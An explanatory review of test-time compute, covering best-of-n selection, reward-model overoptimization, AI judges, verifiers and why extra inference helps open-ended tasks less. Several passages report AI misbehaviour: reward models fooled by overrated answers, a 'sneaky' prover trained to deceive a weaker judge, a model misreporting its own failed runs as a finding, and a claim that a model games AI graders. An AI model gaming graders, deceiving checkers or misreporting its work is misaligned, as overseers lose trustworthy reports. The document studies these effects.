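Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers, so the number of comparisons also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain is at most

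σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. K measures how far the chosen answers depart from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about ln n − 1. The second limit exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and nobody has any information about answers outside the comparisons. Once n is well above 2pM, more samples add nothing. Doubling the second limit would take about eight trillion relevant comparisons instead of a thousand.

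The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise, which might have made the formula useless in practice. Aouad and colleagues tested it by having a 70-billion-parameter model judge pairs of answers in place of humans, then training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of these comparisons. The formula fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%, a better fit than the alternatives they tried.

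### When more samples make the choice worse

With normally distributed errors, extra samples may help very little, but they never hurt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that extra samples can hurt with real reward models. Because human judgments are expensive, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons to predict its choices. A smaller model then picked the sample it scored highest out of n, and the 6-billion-parameter model scored that pick.

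Writing d for √K, they found that the true gain from best-of-n follows the curve

d (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. If a curve of this shape peaks at 100 samples, it has lost about a quarter of its peak gain by 10,000 samples and would lose all of it by about 5 million.

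Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus such an error, average quality rises with the score at a constant rate of r², where r is the correlation between score and quality. At r = 0.5, a quarter of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, however high the score. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as errors with a different distribution.

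Heavy-tailed errors, which are usually small but occasionally huge, can cause such a fall. Suppose a judge scores 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly but gives the other one a score five standard deviations above average, whatever its quality. If the samples include such an answer, the judge will nearly always pick it, even though it is on average no better than a random answer.

| Samples | Gain if no answer is overrated | Chance of at least one overrated answer | Expected gain |
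|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

This judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.99 with quality, so it could easily look almost perfect in a test on a few hundred ordinary answers. But with best-of-n, a single badly overrated answer beats all the others. A test suite that accepts some wrong programs is a milder problem, because on any one task the share of passing programs that are right doesn't change as the developer samples more.

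In Gao and colleagues' experiments, answer quality peaked higher when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Answers from a 6-billion-parameter model and a 1.2-billion-parameter one peaked in quality after nearly the same amount of selection, and the smaller model gained more. Selection therefore narrows the gap between a small model and a large one, but the quality of the reward model determines how many samples are worth drawing.

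### The first trained scorer for school mathematics

Cobbe and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2021 with their reward model for school arithmetic. A 6-billion-parameter model with the reward model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the reward model gave about the same gain as making the model 30 times larger.

Cobbe and colleagues trained the reward model on 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, labelling each solution by whether its final answer was right. With only a few training problems, the method did no better than taking a single answer from the model. They suspected that with so little data the reward model memorised the right answers before it learned what sound reasoning looks like.

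In "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled per test problem up to 400, then began to fall. The paper concludes that a larger search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that fool the reward model. Letting the top-scoring solutions vote on the answer helped, probably because one overrated solution can't win a vote alone. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

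Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large model writing solutions and a small one scoring them did much better than the reverse. Scoring therefore takes little compute, but they took the result as a sign that the reward model often relies on coarse clues instead of checking the reasoning. Such clues can be enough to separate good solutions from ordinary mistakes, but a large search may find wrong solutions that share the clues of good ones.

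### Improving an AI judge

An AI judge doesn't need its own training data for each task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much extra compute and better prompting can improve one. Its judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a task and two attempts at it, then scores each attempt. Most AI judges report only the model's most likely score, but Kwok and colleagues average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.

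The judge was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long tasks an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge gives a successful attempt a higher score than a failed attempt at the same task, so guessing would get 50%.

| Change to the judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Using the probabilities of 20 possible scores instead of one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
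| Averaging 16 readings instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Scoring three criteria separately instead of one | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria are that the attempt meets every requirement, its output has the expected form, and the logs contain no signs of failure.

Finer scores help because coarse ones often tie. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. In the other, it gave up waiting and compared the results on a faster copy of the database, which didn't prove that the new query worked on the real one. The judge's review mentioned the flaw but described it mildly. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 readings and scored the right one higher in the other 12. Averaging over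 a 20-point scale, it scored the right attempt higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times. Breaking the original ties at random would have given 56 correct choices on average.

A pairwise accuracy of 78% is less useful when there are many attempts to choose from. If only one attempt is right, and scores for right and wrong attempts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a judge this accurate would rank the right one first about 52% of the time among five attempts and about 10% of the time among 100. With 100 attempts, that is ten times better than guessing, but a developer who needs that many samples to get one right answer will still usually end up with a wrong one.

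For their main result, Kwok and colleagues drew five attempts per task from GPT-5.5. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. The attempts the judge chose succeeded on 86.5%. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the judge's improvement over a single attempt amounts to about three tasks.

Kwok and colleagues also report that a perfect judge could reach 98.9%, but that figure counts a task as solved if any attempt on the benchmark's public leaderboard solved it. Those attempts come from many models using different software, so they are less likely to all fail on the same task than five attempts by one model. On about 8% of tasks, all five attempts by one model failed, leaving no correct attempt for a judge to find. Using the larger pool would mean running every system on the leaderboard.

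### Training a model to choose

A developer can also train a model to choose among answers. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters a problem and up to 16 solutions, and rewarded it for naming a correct one. They used problems that the solving model got right less than half the time, and made sure each set contained at least one correct solution.

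On mathematics, the trained model chose about as well as an untrained model nearly five times its size. It was also effective on solutions from models stronger than the one that wrote its training examples. Choosing among eight solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 69.2% to 78.3%.

The table compares the two studies. Its last column shows how much of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice each method closed.

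| Task and pool of attempts | One attempt | Chosen attempt | At least one right | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 5 by GPT-5.5, AI judge | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 1 each by three models, AI judge | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| AIME 2025, 8 by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained selector | 37.9% | 54.2% | 60.0% | 74% |
| HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition), same model, trained selector | 25.0% | 36.3% | 53.3% | 40% |
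| LiveCodeBench (programming problems), same model, trained selector | 33.5% | 36.8% | 45.6% | 28% |

Plain majority voting scored 52.6% on AIME 2025, so voting alone achieved most of the selector's gain there. On HMMT, voting did no better than a single attempt, and the selector helped more.

Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on programming partly to the training signal, because a selector that learns from unit tests also learns from errors in those tests. A program can also fail in more ways than a calculation, such as by mishandling unusual inputs or running too slowly.

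### Dividing the budget between answers and checks

A judge that reasons at length before it scores can use more compute than the model that wrote the answer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* compares such a judge with a small reward model on AIME 2025. Writing 32 solutions took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Scoring them all took the reward model 2% of that compute and the reasoning judge 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. With the same total compute, a developer who runs the reasoning judge once on every solution can generate only about 40% as many solutions as one who uses the reward model.

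Choosing the solution that the low-compute reward model scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% from majority voting but above the 51.9% from a single attempt. Combining the reward model with majority voting gave 69.1%. The combined method groups solutions by final answer, averages the scores in each group and subtracts a penalty from small groups, so it rarely picks a single overrated solution.

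The reasoning judge did better than this combination only above a total budget of about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute needed to write 35 solutions. With a small budget, it is better to write more solutions, because the next one has a good chance of being the first correct one. Once most problems have at least one correct solution, the developer gains more from choosing carefully among the solutions.

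An AI judge is more useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied web research with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find. One question asks for a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a famous record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game means searching through many candidates, but checking a proposed game takes only a few searches for each condition. The open-weight model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one.

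With eight attempts and majority voting, GLM-4.5 got 35.7% of questions right. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised accuracy to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls per question. Having the same model check the original eight answers instead raised accuracy to 45% and took only about 100 more calls. The test used 100 questions, so the difference between 40.8% and 45% could be chance, but checking took far fewer extra tool calls. A second model, K2, showed the same pattern.

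Checking has less of an advantage over answering on easier questions. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, K2 used 6.2 calls to answer and 5.8 to check, so another attempt took only slightly more calls than a check. BrowseComp also suits checking because its questions list conditions that a judge can look up one by one. The judge collects new evidence from the web, whereas a judge that only rereads an answer can use only that answer and its own knowledge.

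### Proofs in ordinary prose

No program can directly check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, so an AI judge or a person has to read it. Training a judge to do this is harder than training one to score arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues could label solutions automatically by comparing final answers, and they accepted that some solutions with faulty reasoning would count as right. That matters little if the developer only wants the number. In a proof, the reasoning itself has to be correct, so the labels have to come from expert readers or from a formal version of the proof.

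The judge also has to notice a single bad step in a long argument, such as the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. Reading the proof several times helps only if the judge misses errors at random. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's mistakes are often not random, at least on command-line tasks. A single reading was right 74.7% of the time. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority of 16 readings would have been right about 98% of the time, but averaging 16 readings raised accuracy to only 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute the small gain to biases that the readings share on harder examples.

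An AI judge can still screen proofs for expert readers, just as a faulty test suite can screen programs. But it can't settle whether a proof is valid, so the number of proofs a developer can use still depends on how many the experts can read.

### Training answers to be easier to check

Instead of improving the judge, a developer can train the answering model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics, using a large model to write solutions and a small one to judge them. The two came from the GPT-4 family and differed by about three orders of magnitude in training compute. Training alternated between two stages:

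1. The small model learns to predict whether the large model's solutions are correct.
2. The large model plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the small model rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the small model rates highly.

The sneaky solutions then go into the small model's next round of training, so tricks that fooled it before stop working. At first the large model could easily fool the small one, and training ended when it no longer could.

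In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), rewarding the large model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. When the model was trained with the prover-verifier game instead, people judged its solutions about as accurately as before training, but its own accuracy improved only half as much.

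In the earlier cost formula, this training lowers p, the chance that a sample is right, in exchange for a better check. That can be worthwhile when people do the checking, because their time is usually the largest cost. The training also makes overrated answers rarer, which matters more as the number of samples grows. But the experiment covered only one set of problems, and the game needs correct answers to train on. Kirchner and colleagues also found that people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, so the same method can produce a model that is better at misleading people.

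### Do the judge and the generator make the same mistakes?

If the judge shares a misconception with the model that writes the answers, the judge will give high scores to the wrong answers that the model produces most often. If they share a misconception on 10% of questions, accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many samples the developer draws.

An extreme case is a model that judges its own work. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on mathematics problems. The first method scored each solution by the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether it was correct. The second also trained the model to answer that question, using solutions it had written during reinforcement learning, which had already been marked. The trained version matched the other's accuracy with 8 to 32 times fewer samples. So a model can learn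 to recognise many of its own mistakes, though part of the gain came from better solutions, because the extra training also improved single attempts.

The results on combining scores with votes also suggest that the reward model's mistakes overlap only partly with those of the model that wrote the solutions. In the budget comparison, both models had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so they had a good deal in common. Even so, adding the reward model's scores to the vote raised accuracy by 2.5 points, which would not have happened if it had always favoured the most popular wrong answers. That gain is a small part of what a perfect judge could have added, and Korman's inverse model chose correctly on only 38% of the arithmetic questions where right samples were in the minority.

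A judge from a different model family than the generator may help. Zeng and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for web research, was poor at checking answers, so they used GLM-4.5 as the checker. Accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 43% for a single attempt to 69% with 16 checked attempts. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the judge's different background and how much from its being better at checking. A direct test would compare two judges that are equally accurate on ordinary pairs of answers, one related to the generator and one not, on questions where the generator's most common answer is wrong.

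## Why does extra inference add less to open-ended work?

Extra inference compute improves essays, advice and plans less than it improves proofs and tested code. There are three plausible explanations. There may be no way to tell which answer is better, the sampled answers may be so alike that choosing among them makes little difference, or the model may lack knowledge that the task requires, which more samples can't supply.

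Each explanation has a different remedy, as the earlier best-of-n formula for a noisy judge shows. If a model's answers have average quality μ and standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the answer that a judge with correlation r picks from n samples is

μ + r × σ × E(n)

| Explanation | What is too low | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can recognise the better answer | r | A better judge |
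| The samples are too alike | σ | More varied samples of the same average quality |
| The model lacks the knowledge | μ | More training, or information from outside the model |

Because E(n) grows slowly in every case, a small gain alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose people rate answers out of ten and a judge chooses among 64 samples, for which E(n) is 2.34. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the judge's correlation with quality is 0.3, the gain is 0.7 points. The gain is also 0.7 points if the standard deviation is 0.3 and the judge is perfect. Researchers have to measure the spread of the samples or the accuracy of the judge separately to tell these cases apart.

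### Answers that are too alike

The best evidence that samples are too alike comes from *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, a study from November 2026. It covers three small models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, all of them instruction-tuned, which means that they had the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The researchers used 250 prompts in three groups:

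- 120 open-ended prompts, such as brainstorming, creative writing and general questions, with no single right answer
- 80 questions with a known answer that has to be written in prose, nearly all from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception
- 50 competition mathematics problems with an exact answer

Each model answered every prompt 64 times, and the researchers compared what a user would get from the first 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 answers. Since a program can't count votes on free text, they grouped answers by meaning. A separate small model converted each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. A program then grouped the answers whose lists were close together and returned the most central answer in the largest group. For mathematics, it compared only the final answers.

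GPT-4o mini scored the chosen prose answers from 1 to 10 but played no part in choosing them. Two of the researchers also scored 100 answers without seeing its scores. The average of their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4o mini's, and the two researchers' ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other.

| Model | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, best vote | Open-ended, one answer | Open-ended, best vote |
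|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 74% | 7.62 | 7.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 52% | 7.83 | 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 29% | 7.92 | 8.10 |

The figures average two runs. The vote columns use whichever number of samples did best, which slightly overstates the benefit of voting. On a larger set of 200 mathematics problems, Qwen improved from 59% to 67.5% with 32 samples, a smaller gain but clearly more than chance would explain.

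On open-ended prompts, no model gained more than 0.30 points. With up to 64 samples, Qwen only matched the score Gemma got with one. On the prose questions with known answers, the effect of voting was indistinguishable from chance. This would be expected if most samples repeat the same misconception, because voting picks the model's most common answer.

The researchers suggest that extra inference adds less to open-ended work because the samples hardly differ. On the median open-ended prompt, 97% of Qwen's answers fell into one group. When they asked "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 answers opened with the same framing and varied only in which factors they listed.

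They then tested whether the model's size or its training caused this sameness. Before instruction tuning, the same Qwen model gave much more varied answers, with only 38% in the largest group. A larger, 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version gave answers as uniform as the small one's, though they tried it on only 20 prompts. They concluded that instruction tuning, not small size, made the answers alike.

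This comparison is rough. The paper reports that all these shares are based on eight answers per prompt, but a median of 97% is impossible with eight answers. That figure fits 62 out of 64, while the untuned model's 38% fits three out of eight. If the two figures come from different numbers of samples, the grouping method could explain part of the gap.

### Can more variety help?

The researchers tried to make the samples less alike by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, but this made the final answers worse. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points. Voting then recovered about 0.17 points, which could be chance, leaving the result 0.64 points worse than a single answer at the normal temperature.

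Using the untuned model didn't help either, because its answers varied more but scored 2.23 points lower, and voting among them still gave worse results than one answer from the tuned model. Part of that gap may come from unpolished formatting, since the researchers ran the untuned model without the usual chat format. They did not try other ways to vary the answers, such as giving the model a different prompt for each sample.

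The study shows that voting gains little on these prompts, but some of the 64 answers may still be better than the one chosen. Voting by meaning returns the most typical answer, which need not be the best. The researchers also had the model choose the answer most consistent with the rest, which gained 0.33 points with eight samples and nothing measurable with 64. Returning the longest answer did no better than generating only one. None of these methods selects for quality, so if three of the 64 answers about the horse were excellent, a vote would almost certainly miss them.

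The grouping method also makes the answers look more alike than they are because, as the researchers acknowledge, it can put two answers with the same layout but different substance in the same group. A direct test would be to have people rate all 64 answers to each prompt and compare the best with the average. If the best answer were much better, the main problem would be recognising it.

### ModeX and larger models

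*ModeX* (2026), by Choi and Li, reports better results with a similar method, which links answers that share words and phrases, finds the dominant group and returns its most central member. Like voting by meaning, it uses no judge or reward model. Choi and Li report that, with models of at least 7 billion parameters, it consistently did better than a single answer on summaries, programs and mathematics.

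The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different tasks and different sizes of model. Answers to programming and math problems can be checked. A summary has no single right version, but it can misreport the source text or leave out an important fact. If those errors vary between samples, the summary most similar to the others will avoid many of them. Advice on buying a horse has no source text to misreport, so choosing the most typical answer can't avoid errors of that kind.

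The effect of model size is unclear. Results from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger and have had much more post-training. The small-model study's only evidence on size is the test on 20 prompts, which measured how similar the answers were, not how good they were. A frontier model's answers may vary more in quality because it can attempt more ambitious ones, or its extra post-training may make them even more uniform.

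### Recognising a better report

In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) studied a task where judging quality is the main difficulty. Their system summarises a table of data, draws charts and writes a short interpretation of each chart. No test can show whether an interpretation is insightful, so they used an AI judge.

They wrote three versions of the judge's instructions and compared the resulting rankings with those of four people experienced in data science. The strictest version agreed best with the experts. On a dataset about academic papers, it put about 78% of pairs of reports in the same order as an expert did (Kendall's τ of 0.55).

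The experts agreed only moderately with each other about the reports used to test the strictest judge. Based on published agreement figures, the average correlation between two experts' rankings was about 0.45 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other. The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.60 and 0.72, respectively, so it predicted an expert's ranking at least as well as another expert would have. Each ranking covered only five reports, so these numbers are uncertain, but they suggest that a better judge can't fully solve the problem, because readers partly disagree about which report is better.

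Gan and colleagues then tested whether AI judges could make better use of a fixed compute budget. Each run could produce up to 125 reports, from five summaries, five charts per summary and five interpretations per chart. Judges discarded weak candidates after each stage, and the system used the saved compute for more runs. When they discarded 60% at each stage, the average score rose from 61.64 to 65.86 out of 100. Discarding 80% gave a lower average, possibly because the judges at the early stages sometimes rejected work that the final judge would have scored highly.

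The gain of 4.2 points is about a third of the original standard deviation, and it comes mostly from removing the worst reports. The highest scores stayed about the same, and people found the best reports from different settings hard to tell apart. A user who wants one excellent report would therefore have gained little.

Gan and colleagues also scored the reports with a weaker judge than the one they checked against people. They compared GPT-4o with experts, but used the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano to discard candidates and score the final reports. The five reports in each comparison ranged from worst to best, which is an easier test than choosing among good ones. So the experiment shows that an AI judge can remove poor work, but gives little evidence that one can pick out the best.

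### Facts the model never learned

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested how reasoning for longer affects a model's recall of facts. They gave 14 reasoning models questions from three benchmarks, without access to the web or other tools, and told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They varied how long the models reasoned by using each model's own setting where it had one, and otherwise by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

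Longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini answered about the same share of questions correctly when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, but nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but mainly because the smallest reasoning budgets cut them off before they finished.

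Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Where longer reasoning reduced errors, it was mostly because the model declined more often. For example, 93% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA by reasoning longer became "I don't know".

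In one example, gpt-oss-20b began by guessing that a researcher had "maybe" received an award in 2005, then made up supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. In the cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The reasoning at high effort was more than eight times as long, so the guess probably came later in tokens, although they describe it as appearing earlier. Most of the extra reasoning came after the guess.

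Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the limit. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from the question. Extra reasoning only processes what the trained model already contains, so it can't add information about the answer. If the model knows nothing about the birthday, its answer has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however long it reasons and however many sampled answers are combined by voting.

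A verifier changes this, because it brings in information from outside the model. If 1,000 guesses are drawn at random from the days of the year, the chance that at least one is right is about 94%, and a reliable verifier would find it. So a model that lacks a fact can still reach the right answer by guessing repeatedly, if its guesses can be checked. In practice, whoever holds the register of births could look up the date instead.

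The argument doesn't apply to mathematics, because the answer to a stated problem follows from the problem itself. Extra reasoning can uncover consequences the model hadn't yet worked out. Open-ended work is only partly like this. Advice on buying a horse, for example, depends partly on reasoning about costs and time, where more thought may help, and partly on facts about the buyer, which the model can get only by asking.

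A model with tools can also use inference compute to gather new information. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, GLM-4.5 used extra searches to find answers and to check them. The study of closed-book questions shows the limits of rethinking what a model already knows, so it isn't evidence against using inference compute to gather new information.

### Professional work with frontier models

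In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment.

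*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

Scores like these compare different models, so they can't show whether a hundred attempts or longer reasoning would have changed the outcome. But two of the October failures suggest that the effect of extra inference depends on the task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Extra inference compute might have helped here, because a second look at the failed runs could have caught the error.

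Fable 5.1 failed because its graphic was cluttered, even though Epoch had given it many examples of the house style. A designer can spot clutter at a glance, so drawing 20 graphics would help if one of them were clean. But if the model has not learned what makes a graphic clean, all 20 may be cluttered, and the remedy is a better model. Epoch removed a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try.

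Other evidence suggests that progress on professional work comes mainly from better models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 points on its internal test of consulting, finance and design projects while writing 22% fewer tokens. On another professional benchmark, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the cost, even with Fable at its maximum reasoning setting. These are a company's claims about its own product, and the models differ in many ways besides the amount of inference compute they used.

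The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's combined index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at the setting below. The index mixes many kinds of task, so this is weak evidence about open-ended work. He also thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. If he is right, an AI judge would be less reliable at choosing among Astra's answers than the judge's accuracy on other models suggests.

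The Remote Labor Index is a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release matched the professional on only 2.5% of projects, and that newer models do substantially better. The newer models also had better software for carrying out the work, so the results don't separate the effect of training from the effect of how the agents use inference compute.

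### The funding decision again

The foundation choosing between two research projects mainly lacks a way to recognise the better answer. With a perfect judge, it would need only one memo in favour of each project.

Of the 1,000 memos in the earlier example, 620 recommend funding one project and 380 recommend the other, so lack of variety is not the problem here.

Missing knowledge is part of the reason no check exists. The best evidence about which project to fund would be what each one discovers. Those results don't exist yet, so neither the model nor the proposals contain them, and longer reasoning can't recover them.

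Judging proposals well also takes skill that current models may lack. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments. More training could improve the memos, but the projects' outcomes would still be uncertain.

The foundation would do better to use its extra compute to gather evidence. A model could search for earlier attempts at the same experiment, check whether the planned sample is large enough to detect the expected effect, and look up how the applicants' previous projects ended. Somebody can check each of these findings. The foundation could also pay for a small pilot of each project, which would cost more than a thousand memos but would provide information that it couldn't get from any number of memos.

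## Does training on checkable tasks remove the need for a check later?

Reasoning models look like a counterexample to much of the argument so far. They use their inference compute within one long answer, and nothing outside the model checks the work along the way. Yet in the test results that Ruiloba Portilla analysed, scores rose with the number of tokens before levelling off, with no verifier choosing the answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes these models' advantage partly to longer thinking and partly to the training that taught them to reason. That training relies on automatic checks. If it teaches a model to check itself, a developer may not need a verifier once the model is in use.

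### How the check gets into the model

Developers make a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade, mostly in mathematics and code. Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes many attempts at a problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs each finished program on a set of tests.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that reasoning like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely, and reasoning like that in the failed attempts less likely.

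The program grades only the result, but the training changes how the model works. Attempts where the model goes back to correct a mistake are more likely to end in the right answer, so the model does this more often after training. Kim argues that the training also leads the model's internal state to contain information about whether the work so far is right, because a model has to detect a mistake before it can correct it.

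Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step solution wrong 5% of the time. Without corrections, it reaches the right answer 36% of the time. If it learns to notice and repair four-fifths of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 1% and it succeeds 82% of the time, with no outside check. Whether more reasoning helps further depends on why it missed the remaining mistakes. If it missed them at random, a second reading that again repairs four-fifths would raise success to 96%. If it doesn't recognise them as mistakes, success stays at 82% however often it rereads.

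### Checks in training and checks at work

The developer has the correct answers during training, but a user with a new problem doesn't. The user may have only a description of the program they want and no tests. Kim notes that a model can then write its own tests from the description, but these are weaker.

A developer pays once for a check used in training, and it can improve every later answer, whereas checking answers at work costs money each time. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates what a good training task is worth. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, at 500,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. The paper concludes that AI companies will soon pay a few thousand dollars for each well-made task, though its authors' company sells such tasks and so has an interest in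 that conclusion. At $2,400 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $24 million. At $100 per expert review, the same money would check 240,000 answers, or one in 1,250 of a single day's 300 million queries in the earlier example.

In July 2025, Wei turned the training side of this into a general claim, which he called verifier's law. It holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. He lists five conditions:

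1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions to a problem by how good they are.

Under these conditions, a developer can make many informative training updates. Most benchmarks don't meet the fifth condition because they mark each answer only as right or wrong, but averaging those marks over many examples gives a graded score. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

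His main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says that benchmarks failing the first four conditions would have trouble becoming popular. Popular benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about progress on tasks that are hard to check. The law also covers only how easily a developer can train a model, not whether the trained model still needs a verifier.

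### Greenblatt's three tiers

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that easy checking helps with software engineering (SWE) tasks in two ways: companies can train models on these tasks more easily, and a model can keep working on them at run time, using the check to correct itself. He sorts tasks into three tiers, and the table gives an example of each.

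| Tier | Check during training | Check while the model works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to check | Yes | Yes | Rewriting a program so that its outputs match the original's |
| Checkable in training only | Yes | Not easily | A competition problem without its official answer |
| Harder to check | Difficult | Difficult | Choosing which research project to fund |

Greenblatt guesses that the performance gap between the top two tiers is much larger than the gap between the bottom two. If he is right, checking answers when the model is in use matters more than checking them during training, and training can't remove the need for the later check.

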